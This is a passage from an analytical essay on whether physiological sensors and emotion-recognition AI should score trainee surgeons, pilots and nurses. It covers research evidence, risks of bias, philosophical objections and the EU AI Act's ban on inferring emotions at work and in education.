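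The flight-simulator study by Lawrynczyk and colleagues gives results for individual pilots. For the two most experienced, skin response correlated with performance in opposite directions (−0.67 and 0.77). But the instructor rated only seven manoeuvres per pilot, and with seven points, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The difference between these two pilots may therefore be partly due to chance.

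Across all the pilots, however, manoeuvres with low ratings came with stronger skin responses than those with middling ratings. An assessor who based a rule on this group result would take marks off for strong responses, even from the six pilots who flew better when their responses were strong. As with the residents, the study did not test whether any reading predicted how well a pilot flew later.

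### Why high arousal goes with both good and bad performance

Lawrynczyk and colleagues started from the Yerkes–Dodson law, the proposal that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse. If it holds, a single arousal reading is ambiguous. In an invented example, performance is 100 − 4(a − p)², where a is the trainee's arousal and p is the level at which that trainee does best. A trainee whose best level is 5 scores 84 at an arousal of either 3 or 7, while a trainee whose best level is 7 scores 36 at 3 and 100 at 7. To turn arousal into a mark, an assessor would need to know each trainee's p, probably for each type of task, and finding it would require measuring performance directly anyway.

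A trainee's arousal can also rise for reasons an instructor would want to encourage, such as noticing a falling blood pressure that everyone else missed. The best way to tell whether stress helps or harms performance is to compare the same person's work with and without a source of stress, but few researchers have done this in surgery. *The effects of stress on surgical performance*, a systematic review, found 19 suitable studies, and only four were crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions.

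The best argument for measuring strain starts from the fact that strain is only loosely related to performance. Lawrynczyk and colleagues describe two pilots who fly equally well, one with attention to spare and the other using all of it. An unexpected radio call might be too much for the second pilot, and an instructor who looked only at the flight path would have no warning. This is plausible, and if it is right, a sensor would detect something that observers can't see.

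Researchers could test whether inferred strain makes assessment more accurate by checking whether, among trainees with equal marks, the more strained ones do worse later. None of the studies here did so. A simpler alternative is to ask trainees about their workload. When van Weelden and colleagues had air force pilots rate their own workload on a five-point scale after each exercise, higher ratings went with less accurate flying. Asking pilots after a flight therefore provides some of the same information, though they might answer less honestly if the answer affected their careers.

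### Brain recordings of surgeons

Surgery has the largest body of work linking brain signals to skill. Much of it uses optical brain imaging (functional near-infrared spectroscopy), which shines near-infrared light through the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* (Hannah, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies that used this and other methods, including EEG, to compare people at different levels of surgical expertise.

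In the best-known study, from 2018, Nemani and colleagues imaged the brains of 30 surgeons, residents and medical students while they cut a pattern, a standard exercise in keyhole surgery. Experts showed less activity than students in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and attention, and more in areas that control movement. The result drew attention because brain imaging appeared to sort people by expertise better than the scores American surgeons need for certification.

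Less prefrontal activity in experts makes sense, since a practised skill needs less conscious control, but it has several weaknesses as a basis for marking. Hannah and colleagues found that the pattern reverses under time pressure, when activity rises in experts and falls in novices. Two of the knot-tying studies in their review each had 62 participants divided in the same way, but one found more prefrontal activity in surgeons than in students and the other found less. Complete beginners may also show little activity. *Optical neuroimaging and neurostimulation in surgical training and assessment* reports that on difficult tasks such as robotic suturing, prefrontal activity takes a long time to appear and even longer to fade. A low reading could therefore come from someone who has mastered the task or someone who has barely begun to engage with it.

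A suturing study with 35 participants, also in the review by Hannah and colleagues, is the hardest to reconcile with scoring trainees on brain activity. After two weeks of training, the novices performed as well as the experts but still had higher prefrontal activity, so a mark based on that activity would have ranked them lower. The novices may have been working harder for the same result and might have failed under pressure, but a longer study would have to show this. Hannah and colleagues call for such research, following the same surgeons through a residency or a whole career. They also note that most of the 19 studies never checked whether the brain data could sort individuals correctly.

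A stress measure can differ between groups on average and still misclassify many individuals. *Multi-method characterization of neurophysiological and biological stress responses in surgical teams* found a higher EEG stress index in novices than in experts during real operations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), and group membership accounted for 21% of the variation. If the groups were of equal size and the readings followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would still misclassify about 30% of people.

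Labels such as "novice" and "expert" are also a problem, because they usually record years of training or number of operations rather than skill. The *Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* describes two studies in which the novices whom a model had classed as experts turned out to have expert skills. Those models used hand and instrument movements, but a brain-based model trained on the same kind of label would also learn to predict seniority, which a training provider can already look up.

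Newer work mostly estimates performance directly instead of assigning those labels. *Functional brain imaging reliably predicts bimanual motor skill performance* (2019) used optical imaging to estimate scores on a surgical certification exercise, and accounted for 73% of the variation in scores.

Subedi, De and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Transformer-Based Foundation Model for Cross-Procedural Skill Assessment*, trained a model on optical recordings of people stitching or putting a breathing tube into the windpipe, to classify each attempt as a pass or a fail. On further attempts by the same people, it was right 88% of the time for stitching and 98% to 100% for the breathing tube. However, 82% of all the stitching attempts had the same result, so always predicting that result would have been nearly as accurate.

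In a harder test, the team used a procedure that the main model had not seen, cutting an emergency airway through the neck. They adjusted the model slightly using some of the 81 attempts, then tested it on people whose attempts had not been used for the adjustment. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. This is good evidence that the recordings contain information about performance that carries over to new people. But the model classified each attempt from a recording made during that same attempt, and an examiner who watched it would already know whether it had succeeded.

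The newest EEG study has the same limit. In *Multimodal deep learning for objective skill assessment in robot-assisted vesico-urethral anastomosis*, Shafiei, Shadpour and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 people, from pre-medical students to surgeons, as they used a surgical robot to join two pieces of pig tissue. The task imitates reconnecting the bladder after prostate removal. Three raters scored the videos without knowing who was operating, and the team sorted each performance into one of three skill levels. A model using EEG and eye tracking matched the raters' level 84% of the time for positioning and inserting the needle and 89% for driving it through the tissue. The team tested the model only on people absent from its training data, which many earlier studies had failed to do.

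The model may have identified experts by their speed, which can be measured without recording brain activity. Experienced participants often finished a step in a few seconds, and the researchers filled the rest of the recording with zeros to reach the required length. They added a component meant to keep the zeros from affecting the model's output, but it may not have fully worked. The wide range of experience among participants also made the task easier. A training programme has to tell one third-year resident from another, and they differ much less than a pre-medical student and a practising surgeon. Shafiei and colleagues also did not test the joins for leaks or follow participants' patients, and they acknowledge both as gaps.

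### Who is likely to be misread

Even if all these averages hold, a score could be badly wrong for particular trainees. Suppose, in a simple model, that a sensor reading equals b + k × arousal, where b is a trainee's resting level and k is how strongly that trainee's body responds. Subtracting a resting baseline removes b but leaves k. If two students' arousal rises by the same 10 units, and one has a k of 1 and the other a k of 0.5, their corrected readings rise by 10 and 5, so the second student looks half as aroused as the first. Z-scores based on each student's own readings would remove k as well, but assessors couldn't use them to tell whether one student was more aroused than another.

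Skin conductance depends on sweat glands and skin as well as on feelings. Some studies have found lower average skin conductance in Black participants than in white ones. The sensor uses an electric current rather than light, so pigment is unlikely to be the direct cause. Sweat-gland activity, the outer layer of the skin or unease in the laboratory might explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a weaker response would raise a trainee's composure score but lower the same trainee's engagement score.

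Pigment matters more for sensors that use light. The wristband in the flight study measured pulse by shining green light into the skin, and optical brain imaging sends light through hair and scalp. Dark skin and dark hair absorb more of that light, which weakens the signal.

EEG electrodes have to reach the scalp, and thick, tightly curled or braided hair can hold them away from it. Poor contact is fairly common even in a laboratory, and Shafiei and colleagues discarded eight electrode positions because of poor signals. Researchers can leave out a bad recording, but a trainee whose recording fails has no score, or has one calculated from the remaining data. If researchers often exclude people with a certain type of hair, the resulting models will also be trained on little data from them.

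Medication can change one signal without changing another. Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart conditions, weaken adrenaline's effect on the heart, so a frightened student's pulse may rise only a little. The nerves that drive sweating use a different chemical messenger, so skin conductance may respond much as it would without the drug. Other drugs, including some antidepressants and bladder medicines, reduce sweating itself. Some musicians already take beta-blockers for stage fright. If heart rate counted towards a composure mark, students would have a reason to do the same, and Messick wanted assessors to weigh consequences of this sort.

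Conditions that affect sweating distort skin conductance readings. A student with hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating) may be close to the sensor's maximum reading before the exercise starts. Nerve damage from diabetes can reduce sweating and make a frightened student look calm.

Even a correct reading can lead to an unfair mark. A student with an anxiety disorder may be highly aroused throughout an exercise and still treat the patient well, so taking marks off for the arousal would penalise the disorder rather than a fault in the treatment. If dread before the exam has already raised the student's baseline, a comparison with that baseline may instead underestimate their arousal during the exercise.

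Many autistic trainees show feelings on their faces in ways that a model using facial EMG or cameras could misclassify if it was trained on other people. Alarms and bright lights may also raise some autistic trainees' arousal for reasons unrelated to how they are managing the patient. A single correction for all autistic trainees would create new errors because autistic people differ a great deal from one another.

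A less obvious gap is handedness, since all 23 of Shafiei and colleagues' participants were right-handed. Brain activity during skilled hand movements differs between the two sides of the head, so nobody knows how well their model would work for a left-handed surgeon. Small samples hide such problems. Patino Melo and colleagues recorded the ethnicity of 26 residents, 19 of whom belonged to a visible minority. The group was unusually diverse, but nine team-level results can't show whether the wristbands worked equally well for everyone.

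### Are human assessors any better?

Supporters of sensors reasonably point out that instructors are also inconsistent and may favour trainees they like or resemble. A trainee's accent or surname does not affect a skin-conductance reading.

The studies above give some idea of the inconsistency. A common measure of agreement between raters is kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Shafiei and colleagues' three raters reached 0.60 for the first step of the task and 0.72 for the second. If the three skill levels had been equally common, a kappa of 0.60 would mean that two raters chose the same level about 73% of the time, and so disagreed on roughly one performance in four. The two physicians in Patino Melo and colleagues' study reached 0.77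 before they discussed their differences. These were experienced raters with detailed scales and video they could replay, so an instructor who is also running the simulation may well do worse.

This is a serious weakness in ordinary assessment, but it supports the case for sensors less than it seems to. Shafiei and colleagues trained their model on the majority vote of those same raters and measured its accuracy as agreement with that vote. If the raters undervalue a certain style of operating, the model will learn to undervalue it too, and those scores will be counted as accurate. Such a study can show that a model imitates raters well, but not that it is better than they are.

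There are also cheaper ways to make human marks more consistent. The reliability of the average of n raters is nr / [1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the reliability of one. If r is 0.60, two raters reach 0.75 and three reach 0.82. More raters won't remove a prejudice they all share, but hiding the trainee's identity may help. Shafiei and colleagues did this by giving their raters anonymous video. Software can also score the movements of hands and instruments, which are at least part of the skill. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of such tools in gallbladder surgery, judges them by Messick's framework and warns that a tool tested only once can look better than one tested on several groups of surgeons, because researchers have had less chance to find its faults. This warning applies to most of the sensor models here, which have been tested only once.

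A fair trial would test the model on trainees whose data were not used to build it. Instructors would mark the trainees' exercises without seeing the sensor data, and the model would score the same exercises. Some months later, new assessors who knew neither result would judge the trainees' work with real patients or in real aircraft. The researchers would then compare how well these judgments were predicted by each of the following: one instructor's mark, two instructors' marks, one instructor's mark plus the sensor score, and one instructor's mark plus a measure of movement. Adding the sensor score would be justified only if it improved the prediction more than either the second instructor's mark or the movement measure did.

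The trial would also have to report errors separately for the groups most likely to be misread, and count failed recordings as errors instead of dropping them. If instructors' marks explain 25% of the differences in later performance and adding the sensor raises this to 27%, the trial would need about 290 trainees to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, ten times as many as in the synchrony study. Checking whether the gain holds for left-handed trainees or those on beta-blockers would take many more.

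## Would scoring inner states be wrong even if the readings were accurate?

Suppose the nursing student's wristband and headband were always accurate. They could distinguish fear from exertion, they worked equally well on every trainee, and a composure score of 41 correctly described how the student felt during the cardiac arrest. Most of the objections so far would no longer apply.

In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, the philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2026) imagines "fully functional" emotion recognition, which is perfectly accurate for everyone, in every culture, in real time. No such system exists, but imagining one is useful because a rule based on the technology's unreliability loses its justification as the technology improves. Prégent thinks the EU's current restrictions have this weakness. In a separate article, Prégent (2026) argues that greater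 accuracy can even be a reason for restraint, since people can keep less to themselves when a system works.

### Which objections depend on error?

*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviewed 43 articles selected from 1,455 search results. The three main concerns were biased and unfair outcomes caused by weak science, the sensitivity of data about emotions, and harm in settings such as work, education, healthcare and policing. Many articles covered more than one.

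Perfect accuracy would remove most of the first concern, since unrepresentative training data and careless labels matter because they lead to wrong readings. But an accurate reading can still be unfair. Booth and colleagues, whom Katirai cites, distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from unfairness, which also depends on whether it was appropriate to measure something in the first place.

The concern about sensitive data would grow, because an accurate system reveals more. The concern about harm would partly remain, since nobody would receive a wrong diagnosis but employers could still monitor their staff's feelings. Katirai's review quotes Podoletz, who argues that democracies should resist emotion recognition in public policing even if it becomes accurate. The review also lists four effects of emotional surveillance, identified by Steinert and Friedrich, that could occur even with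 correct readings: people express themselves less freely, stereotypes about emotions harden, people become alienated from their own feelings, and they face more pressure to control them.

Katirai also compared five sets of ethical guidelines. The most frequent theme was that developers and users should define in advance what the technology is for. McStay and Pavliscak, who wrote one of the sets, consider the technology unsuitable for making assessments and accept it only where the user clearly benefits. Their position is close to the distinction between scoring trainees and giving them feedback, but a training provider that wants to score its trainees would reasonably ask for the reasons behind that position.

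### A true reading with a private cause

In one of Prégent's scenarios, Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, arrives at the hospital after a rough morning, glad to think about surgery instead. The hospital has installed monitors that check whether staff are fit to operate. Before she reaches her first patient's file, a screen shows the words "Not emotionally ready to proceed". The nurses and doctors nearby look up in surprise, because they know her as unusually calm. The system temporarily locks her authority to sign orders for the operation, and a coordinator books her a "well-being debrief". Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which her employer stops her from operating although she insists she is capable.

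Marie is upset, so the reading is accurate. But the message on the screen also implies that someone this upset should not operate. Even perfect emotion recognition can't establish that, because it would show only what Marie feels, not how well she would have operated. Somebody at the hospital chose the threshold, just as somebody chose the nursing student's pass mark of 50.

If the reading is accurate, the trainee also loses her easiest defence, which is to say that it is wrong. She has to explain why it doesn't matter, and that means disclosing her divorce.

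Something similar seems to have happened to a real employee. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed a healthcare aide whose employer monitored emotions. The aide said the employer had criticised a colleague for negative emotions and for not being warm enough with patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, the monitoring led her to disclose her pregnancy even though it had read her mood correctly.

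Marie's hospital could point out that a surgeon distracted by a divorce is no safer than one distracted by anything else. That gives the hospital a reason to know whether she is fit to operate, but not why she is upset. Prégent concludes that the hospital should replace the public alert with a confidential check, or with feedback that only the surgeon sees, unless it can show that visible readings are the only way to protect patients.

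A trainee would be in a weaker position than Marie, whose colleagues can weigh the alert against her years of good work. An examiner who has watched a student for twenty minutes has much less to weigh against a score of 41.

### Mental privacy

Marie's case is partly about privacy. Advocates of "neurorights", proposed rights that would protect the brain and mind, usually rely on three ideas. Mental privacy is control over who learns what is in one's mind. Mental integrity is protection against harmful interference with it. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to make decisions about one's own mind, including the decision to refuse a device that reads or alters it. *Minding Rights*, a study of the foundations of these ideas, warns that people who discuss them often leave their philosophical assumptions unstated. For a trainee, the privacy argument can be stated as follows:

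1. People may keep to themselves the feelings they have not expressed, unless somebody has a strong enough reason to find them out.
2. An accurate sensor reveals such feelings.
3. Giving a mark is not a strong enough reason.
4. Scoring inner states therefore wrongs the trainee.

Several of the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed reasoned in this way. A social worker accepted staff surveys about feelings, because employees could choose what to answer, but objected to a system that inferred the answers from their bodies. A schoolteacher did not want an employer to know even that the teacher was happy, so people with nothing to hide may object too.

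The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has a strong reply, which Prégent discusses at length. People read each other's feelings all the time from blushes, sighs and frowns, and nobody calls this a violation. If an instructor may notice that a student is frightened, it is hard to see why using a device that detects the same fear more reliably should wrong the student.

Prégent answers that people have "expressive discretion", the ability to manage what others see. They can hide a feeling, show part of it, or put on the calm that a job calls for, and they can correct an observer who gets it wrong. A perfect system would defeat this ability because its reading would be the same whatever the person did. Prégent compares this change to the shift from mobile phones to smartphones, in which many small improvements produced a different kind of device.

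The answer is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Prégent assumes that a fully functional system has already become a different practice, so the comparison with phones illustrates this claim without supporting it. The argument also works best against continuous monitoring. A student who wears a headband for twenty minutes regains expressive discretion when it comes off. But the headband can't separate feelings about the exercise from feelings the student brought to it, so a student who arrives grieving will have the grief measured too.

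In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) deny that any such right exists. If they are right, a trainee can't complain merely that an examiner knows their mental state, but could still object to how the examiner found out or used the knowledge. Deducting marks is one such use, so the case against scoring does not depend on a right to privacy.

### Does a trainee owe anyone a feeling?

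An objection to the use itself might run like this:

1. A mark should depend only on how well the trainee can do the job.
2. Doing the job well is a matter of conduct, such as giving the right drug at the right time.
3. What the trainee feels meanwhile is not part of that conduct.
4. Feelings should therefore not affect the mark.

A media worker told Roemmich and colleagues, "Don't worry about how I feel, just let me do my job." Others accepted that an employer could expect professional behaviour, but thought the feelings behind it were none of the employer's business.

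The case against scoring inner states also applies to caring professions, even though patients may want a nurse who really cares. In another of Prégent's scenarios, a minister apologises on television after a teenager has been killed, while viewers' phones show "remorse (10%)", and commentators discuss the score instead of what the minister said. Prégent notes that doctors, nurses and police officers who often speak to bereaved families may have to detach themselves for their own protection, and that families lose nothing if these professionals do it well. A nursing student who breaks bad news gently while feeling little has still done what the family needed. Taking marks off for low sadness would punish a way of coping that may keep the student in the profession.

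A better reply is that feelings can be evidence about competence without being part of it. An accurate reading could identify a pilot who flies well but has no attention to spare, which might help predict who will cope when something goes wrong.

This reply works against the claim that feelings are simply irrelevant. But many facts that help predict performance don't belong in a mark. A custody dispute may well predict worse exam results, yet no examiner would deduct points for it. A mark is supposed to record what the trainee has shown. A worrying prediction is a reason to find out more, perhaps by giving the overstretched pilot a harder flight.

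### Who has the last word on what a trainee feels?

People usually defer to others about their own feelings. If a student says, "I wasn't frightened, I was concentrating," the instructor needs some reason to doubt it. Philosophers call this first-person authority. The argument from it is that:

1. Respecting people includes giving special weight to what they say about their own minds.
2. A scoring system lets a reading override what the trainee says.
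3. Scoring inner states therefore fails to respect the trainee.

Assuming perfect accuracy weakens this argument more than any of the others. If the reading is always right, a trainee who disagrees with it is mistaken or insincere, and nobody has a right to be believed about something they are wrong about. People do misjudge themselves, especially when exhausted, so a tired trainee's confidence is poor evidence of alertness.

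It is unclear how anyone would know that the system was perfect because, as Prégent notes, emotion recognition has no direct record of the truth to check against. If developers test a system against sincere reports and it matches every time, it would contradict only trainees who were lying about their feelings, which would make it a lie detector. If developers use some other test, they have to explain why it should outweigh what sincere people say, and trainees are entitled to that explanation.

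Even if a system identifies a trainee's feelings perfectly, the trainee may understand better than the system what they mean. The student can agree that arousal was high and add that the falling blood pressure caused it and that feeling alarmed was useful. Marie can admit to being upset and still be the best judge of whether surgery will clear her head.

An employer can also go further and tell people what to feel. A teacher told Roemmich and colleagues in an interview that the school district used software to analyse teachers' voices and faces during online lessons. Managers then used the results to "coach" teachers, told them how they ought to feel about their lesson plans, and warned that they might not be rehired.

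### Performing for the sensor

The teacher responded by controlling facial expressions and lowering the tone of voice, so that the software would not register stress or annoyance. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for such work is emotional labour, which means producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. The worry about trainees is that:

1. A trainee who loses marks for being tense has a reason to manage feelings for the sensor.
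2. This takes effort and attention that the patient or the aircraft needs.
3. An assessment should not add such a burden unless it brings a matching benefit.
4. Without that benefit, inner states should not be scored.

The evidence for the burden comes mainly from Roemmich and colleagues, who interviewed 15 American workers in 2021 for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employers used emotion recognition, and the other nine imagined it added to monitoring they already had, such as security cameras. The researchers recruited people who knew about workplace monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only those with strong views about emotions.

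A customer service worker whose software listened to calls and prompted them to smile more said that being monitored was draining. A call-centre worker said it took energy away from the work. Workers also used emotional labour to protect their privacy, since a convincing display hid their feelings from the employer. The researchers emphasise that the system harms workers' autonomy however precise it is.

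Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of burden arise, but not how common they are. Most participants were describing something they had only imagined, and none was a trainee wearing electrodes. The burden could be worse for such trainees because physiological signals are hard to fake, which is part of the reason developers like them. The teacher could put on a calm voice, but few people can keep their palms dry or change their brain rhythms at will. A trainee who wanted a better score would have to change the feeling itself, or find a drug that changed its physical signs.

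A defender of scoring could argue that nurses and pilots already learn to steady themselves, and that if the sensor can't be fooled, the pressure to score well will make trainees calm instead of teaching them to act calm. That would be a benefit if calm reliably improved the work, but strong arousal goes with both good and bad performance, so a trainee who concentrated on being calm could end up treating the patient less well. A training provider could test this by giving every trainee the same sensor, telling a random half that the reading would count, and comparing how well the two groups treated the patient.

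Surveys of wider groups also find unease. Roemmich and colleagues report that when Zhang and colleagues asked about many uses of video analysis, detecting employees' moods to predict their productivity made people more uncomfortable than the average use did. In a study that Katirai describes, men and people with higher incomes and more education were more accepting of emotion recognition at work. Katirai points out that the people who decide whether to introduce it often share these characteristics.

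Discomfort does not prove that a practice is wrong, and these surveys did not cover trainees' views on marks. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi studied workers' and patients' views on privacy using short descriptions that varied the type of data and covered fourteen purposes. Researchers could use the same method to compare "to help you learn" with "to decide your mark" and find out whether trainees object to the sensing or only to the scoring.

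### Room to fail

Trainees use simulators partly so that they can be frightened and confused where nobody gets hurt. The last objection starts from there:

1. Learning a dangerous job requires practice that sometimes goes badly.
2. Trainees avoid such practice when every bad moment goes on their record.
3. Scoring inner states puts even bad moments that led to no mistake on the record.
4. It therefore makes learning harder.

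Prégent observes in a footnote that negative emotions help people learn about themselves and become resilient. If so, a student's panic in week two may help the student stay steady in week ten. A student who knew that panic would be scored might choose an easier exercise, or stay quiet instead of suggesting a diagnosis. Katirai reports McStay's warning that emotion recognition in education could make students express their feelings less freely. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction rather than an experimental result.

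One objection is that all marked work has this effect. Training providers deal with it by separating practice from examinations, and they could do the same with sensors. This objection holds for final examinations, so the argument doesn't show that an examiner may never use a reading. But the argument does give a strong reason to keep readings from practice sessions out of a trainee's record.

Even ungraded feedback can leave people less room to fail if others see it. In another of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred wears a watch and glasses that track his stress. At dinner with friends, the devices detect his desire for a friend's spouse, and two guests see "arousal spike (87%)" on his phone. Alfred has done nothing wrong, but he can no longer deal with the feeling privately. Prégent proposes showing feedback only when the user chooses to open it. By that standard, a debriefing that displays each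 doctor's heart rate to the whole group is badly designed, even if nobody receives a mark.

### Composure where lives are at stake

There is a serious case on the other side. Patients and passengers can't check whether a surgeon or pilot will stay steady in an emergency, and they pay the price if an examiner passes the wrong person. Aviation authorities already require pilots to undergo medical examinations that reveal private facts. Instructors also judge composure by eye, and not always consistently. The argument for scoring is therefore:

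1. Some jobs require people to stay composed under threat.
2. Examiners should test for whatever the job requires, especially when mistakes could kill others.
3. An accurate sensor would measure composure better than an instructor can.
4. Examiners should therefore score the reading.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third uses "composure" in two senses: feeling calm, which the sensor measures, and acting well under pressure, which the patient needs. Marie was upset that morning but acted well, and her colleagues had no complaint about her manner until the screen lit up.

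An armed police officer who is calm can also act worse than one who is afraid. One officer is terrified but sees that a suspect is holding a phone, and does not shoot. Another officer in the same situation is calm and shoots. A score for calm would rank the second officer higher, although the first did what the public needed. It would penalise acting well in spite of fear, which people have traditionally called courage.

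Existing practice supports scoring behaviour more than scoring feelings. An instructor who calls a student composed has mostly seen clear instructions, steady hands and steps done in the right order. Examiners can write these behaviours down, define them and check them on video. Using several raters would make the marks more consistent without physiological data.

The case for scoring is strongest when strain is a warning of mistakes that haven't happened yet. Let p be the probability that a trainee is unsafe, C the harm done by passing an unsafe trainee, and F the harm done by failing a safe one. Failing the trainee does less expected harm than passing when

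p × C > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + C).

If a wrong pass is nine times as harmful as a wrong fail, an examiner who considers only expected harm should fail anyone with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Suppose that a sensor reads every trainee's strain correctly, and that 20 of the 100 trainees who pass a simulated emergency under severe strain would later make a dangerous mistake, compared with 5 in every 100 who pass at ease. If one wrong fail counts as one unit of harm, passing all 100 strained trainees causes 20 × 9 = 180 units and failing them all causes 80. An examiner who cared only about safety would have good reason to consider the strain.

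But failing all 100 means failing 80 safe trainees on the basis of perfectly accurate readings. A harder exercise could separate many of them from the 20 unsafe ones. If it caught 16 of the unsafe trainees and wrongly failed 8 of the safe ones, the total harm would be 4 × 9 + 8 = 44 units. This is the best of the three options unless the burden of each extra exercise exceeds 0.36 units, or about a third of the harm of a wrong fail. The reading helps the examiner choose whom to test again, but the mark still depends on what the trainees do. If it is practical to give everyone the harder exercise, the examiner does not need the reading.

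A simulator can't reproduce every danger, and someone who performs well in one may freeze when the threat is real. This limits what sensor readings from a simulator can prove just as much as it limits what behaviour can, because the feelings a sensor detects there are also reactions to a simulation.

Scoring an inner state makes more sense when controlling it is the skill being taught. If a course teaches officers to slow their heart rate after a shock, measuring how well they can do so measures what they learned, and the argument that inner states are irrelevant has little force. A fair mark would still reward officers for lowering their arousal when asked, rather than for never having been afraid.

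Using the readings for temporary safety decisions is easier to defend than using them for marks. A factory team leader told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery, but also feared that the technology would misread emotions. If an alert were accurate, a supervisor could take an exhausted trainee off a machine for an afternoon without implying that the trainee was bad at the job.

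In Marie's case, Prégent accepts that safety can override emotional privacy, but the hospital would have to show that nothing less intrusive would protect patients. A nursing school that wanted to score composure would find this hard to show, because it could instead make the simulated cardiac arrest more difficult, with a second patient or a missing drug, and mark how the student treated the patients.

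## Where is scoring by emotion inference illegal?

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with a few exceptions. A nursing school there that took marks off for a composure score of 41 would almost certainly be breaking the law, but the Act doesn't protect army recruits. California has passed a narrower ban, AB 1883, which should take effect on 1 January 2027 and protects employees but not students or army recruits.

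EU legislators gave their reasons in recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. They doubted the science, and they thought that students and workers have too little power to resist such systems. Prégent objects that the EU's restrictions will lose their justification as the technology improves. This objection applies to the doubts about the science, but it has less force against the concern about power, because greater accuracy would not make it easier for a student to refuse to wear a headband.

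### The EU ban, condition by condition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025 text) discuss it in paragraphs 239 to 270. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national authorities are likely to start from them. On the Commission's reading, the ban applies only when four conditions all hold: somebody sells or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, it does so in a workplace or an education institution, and it is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

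A company that sells an AI composure scorer to nursing schools can break the ban in Article 5(1)(f), and so can a school that uses it. But the software has to count as AI. Under the Act, an AI system works out from its input how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A screen that plots a student's heart rate against a resting baseline may therefore fall outside the ban. The ban also wouldn't apply to an instructor who looked at the plot, decided that the student had panicked, and took marks off, though the instructor's conclusion might be no sounder than a model's.

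**Inferring emotions.** The Commission wants a wide reading of "emotion" and warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Several of its examples are close to what training systems do:

- A school may use eye tracking in an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect "emotional arousal and anxiousness".
- It may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention.
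- An employer may not measure boredom, or infer anxiety from stress levels, unless the lapse would create a specific danger.

A composure score based on arousal fits this pattern closely, but simply recording an expression does not. The Commission says a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, because a smile is only a visible movement until somebody draws a conclusion from it. By the same logic, EMG software could report that a student's smiling muscle contracted twelve times, but not that the student enjoyed the exercise.

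Mental workload is harder to classify because the Commission doesn't discuss it. A developer could argue that workload measures effort and is closer to fatigue than to fear. That argument is weakened by the Commission's treating attention as covered by the ban, since attention isn't an emotion in the everyday sense either. An estimate of "low" or "high" workload might escape the ban, but a label such as "overwhelmed" would be much harder to defend.

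Interpretations also differ on whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to drop out of a course. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, infers in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the ban seems to leave intentions out, while the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority include them. The think tank also notes that nobody has said whether a mood counts as an emotion. This matters for a system that rates a trainee as generally "low" over a whole course instead of afraid at one moment.

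The inference must also rest on biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term, but the Commission reads the limit into it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The ban therefore covers software that detects frustration from a student's typing rhythm, but not from the student's written reflections. The Commission names EEG, heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric sources. It does not name skin conductance or EMG, but both easily fit the Act's definition of biometric data, which is personal data resulting from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition is stricter because it requires that the data can identify a person. If a court applied that definition here, the ban would not cover many wristbands.

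The ban applies **in workplaces and education institutions**, and the Commission reads both terms broadly. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by an employer or by an organisation they belong to, whether they are employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers. Recruitment and probation count too. Education institutions can be public or private and at any level, and the Commission expressly includes vocational schools and continuous training. It regards the power to issue a certificate as a key feature. A flight school or a hospital's specialist training programme would find it hard to argue that it was neither.

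Legality depends on the institution's involvement. A student may use a language app with emotion recognition at home, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

### When training may use emotion recognition

The Commission allows some training uses. For example, a call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not go to those responsible for human resources, cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion, and have no other effect on the working relationship. In another of its examples, an education institution may use the technology for learning in a role-play, perhaps to train actors or teachers, if the results "cannot impact the evaluation or certification of the person being trained".

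This comes close to the distinction between feedback use and scoring use, but the Commission wrote "cannot", which is a stricter test than "does not". A school that promised to ignore the composure score might fail this test if examiners could still open the file containing it. The debriefing screen in the PREPARE pilot, for example, put residents' readings next to ratings from faculty members. If a European hospital inferred emotions in this way and those faculty members later assessed the same residents, it could hardly claim that the results could not affect the assessment. It would have a stronger case if it gave the readings only to the trainee, or to a coach with no part in marking.

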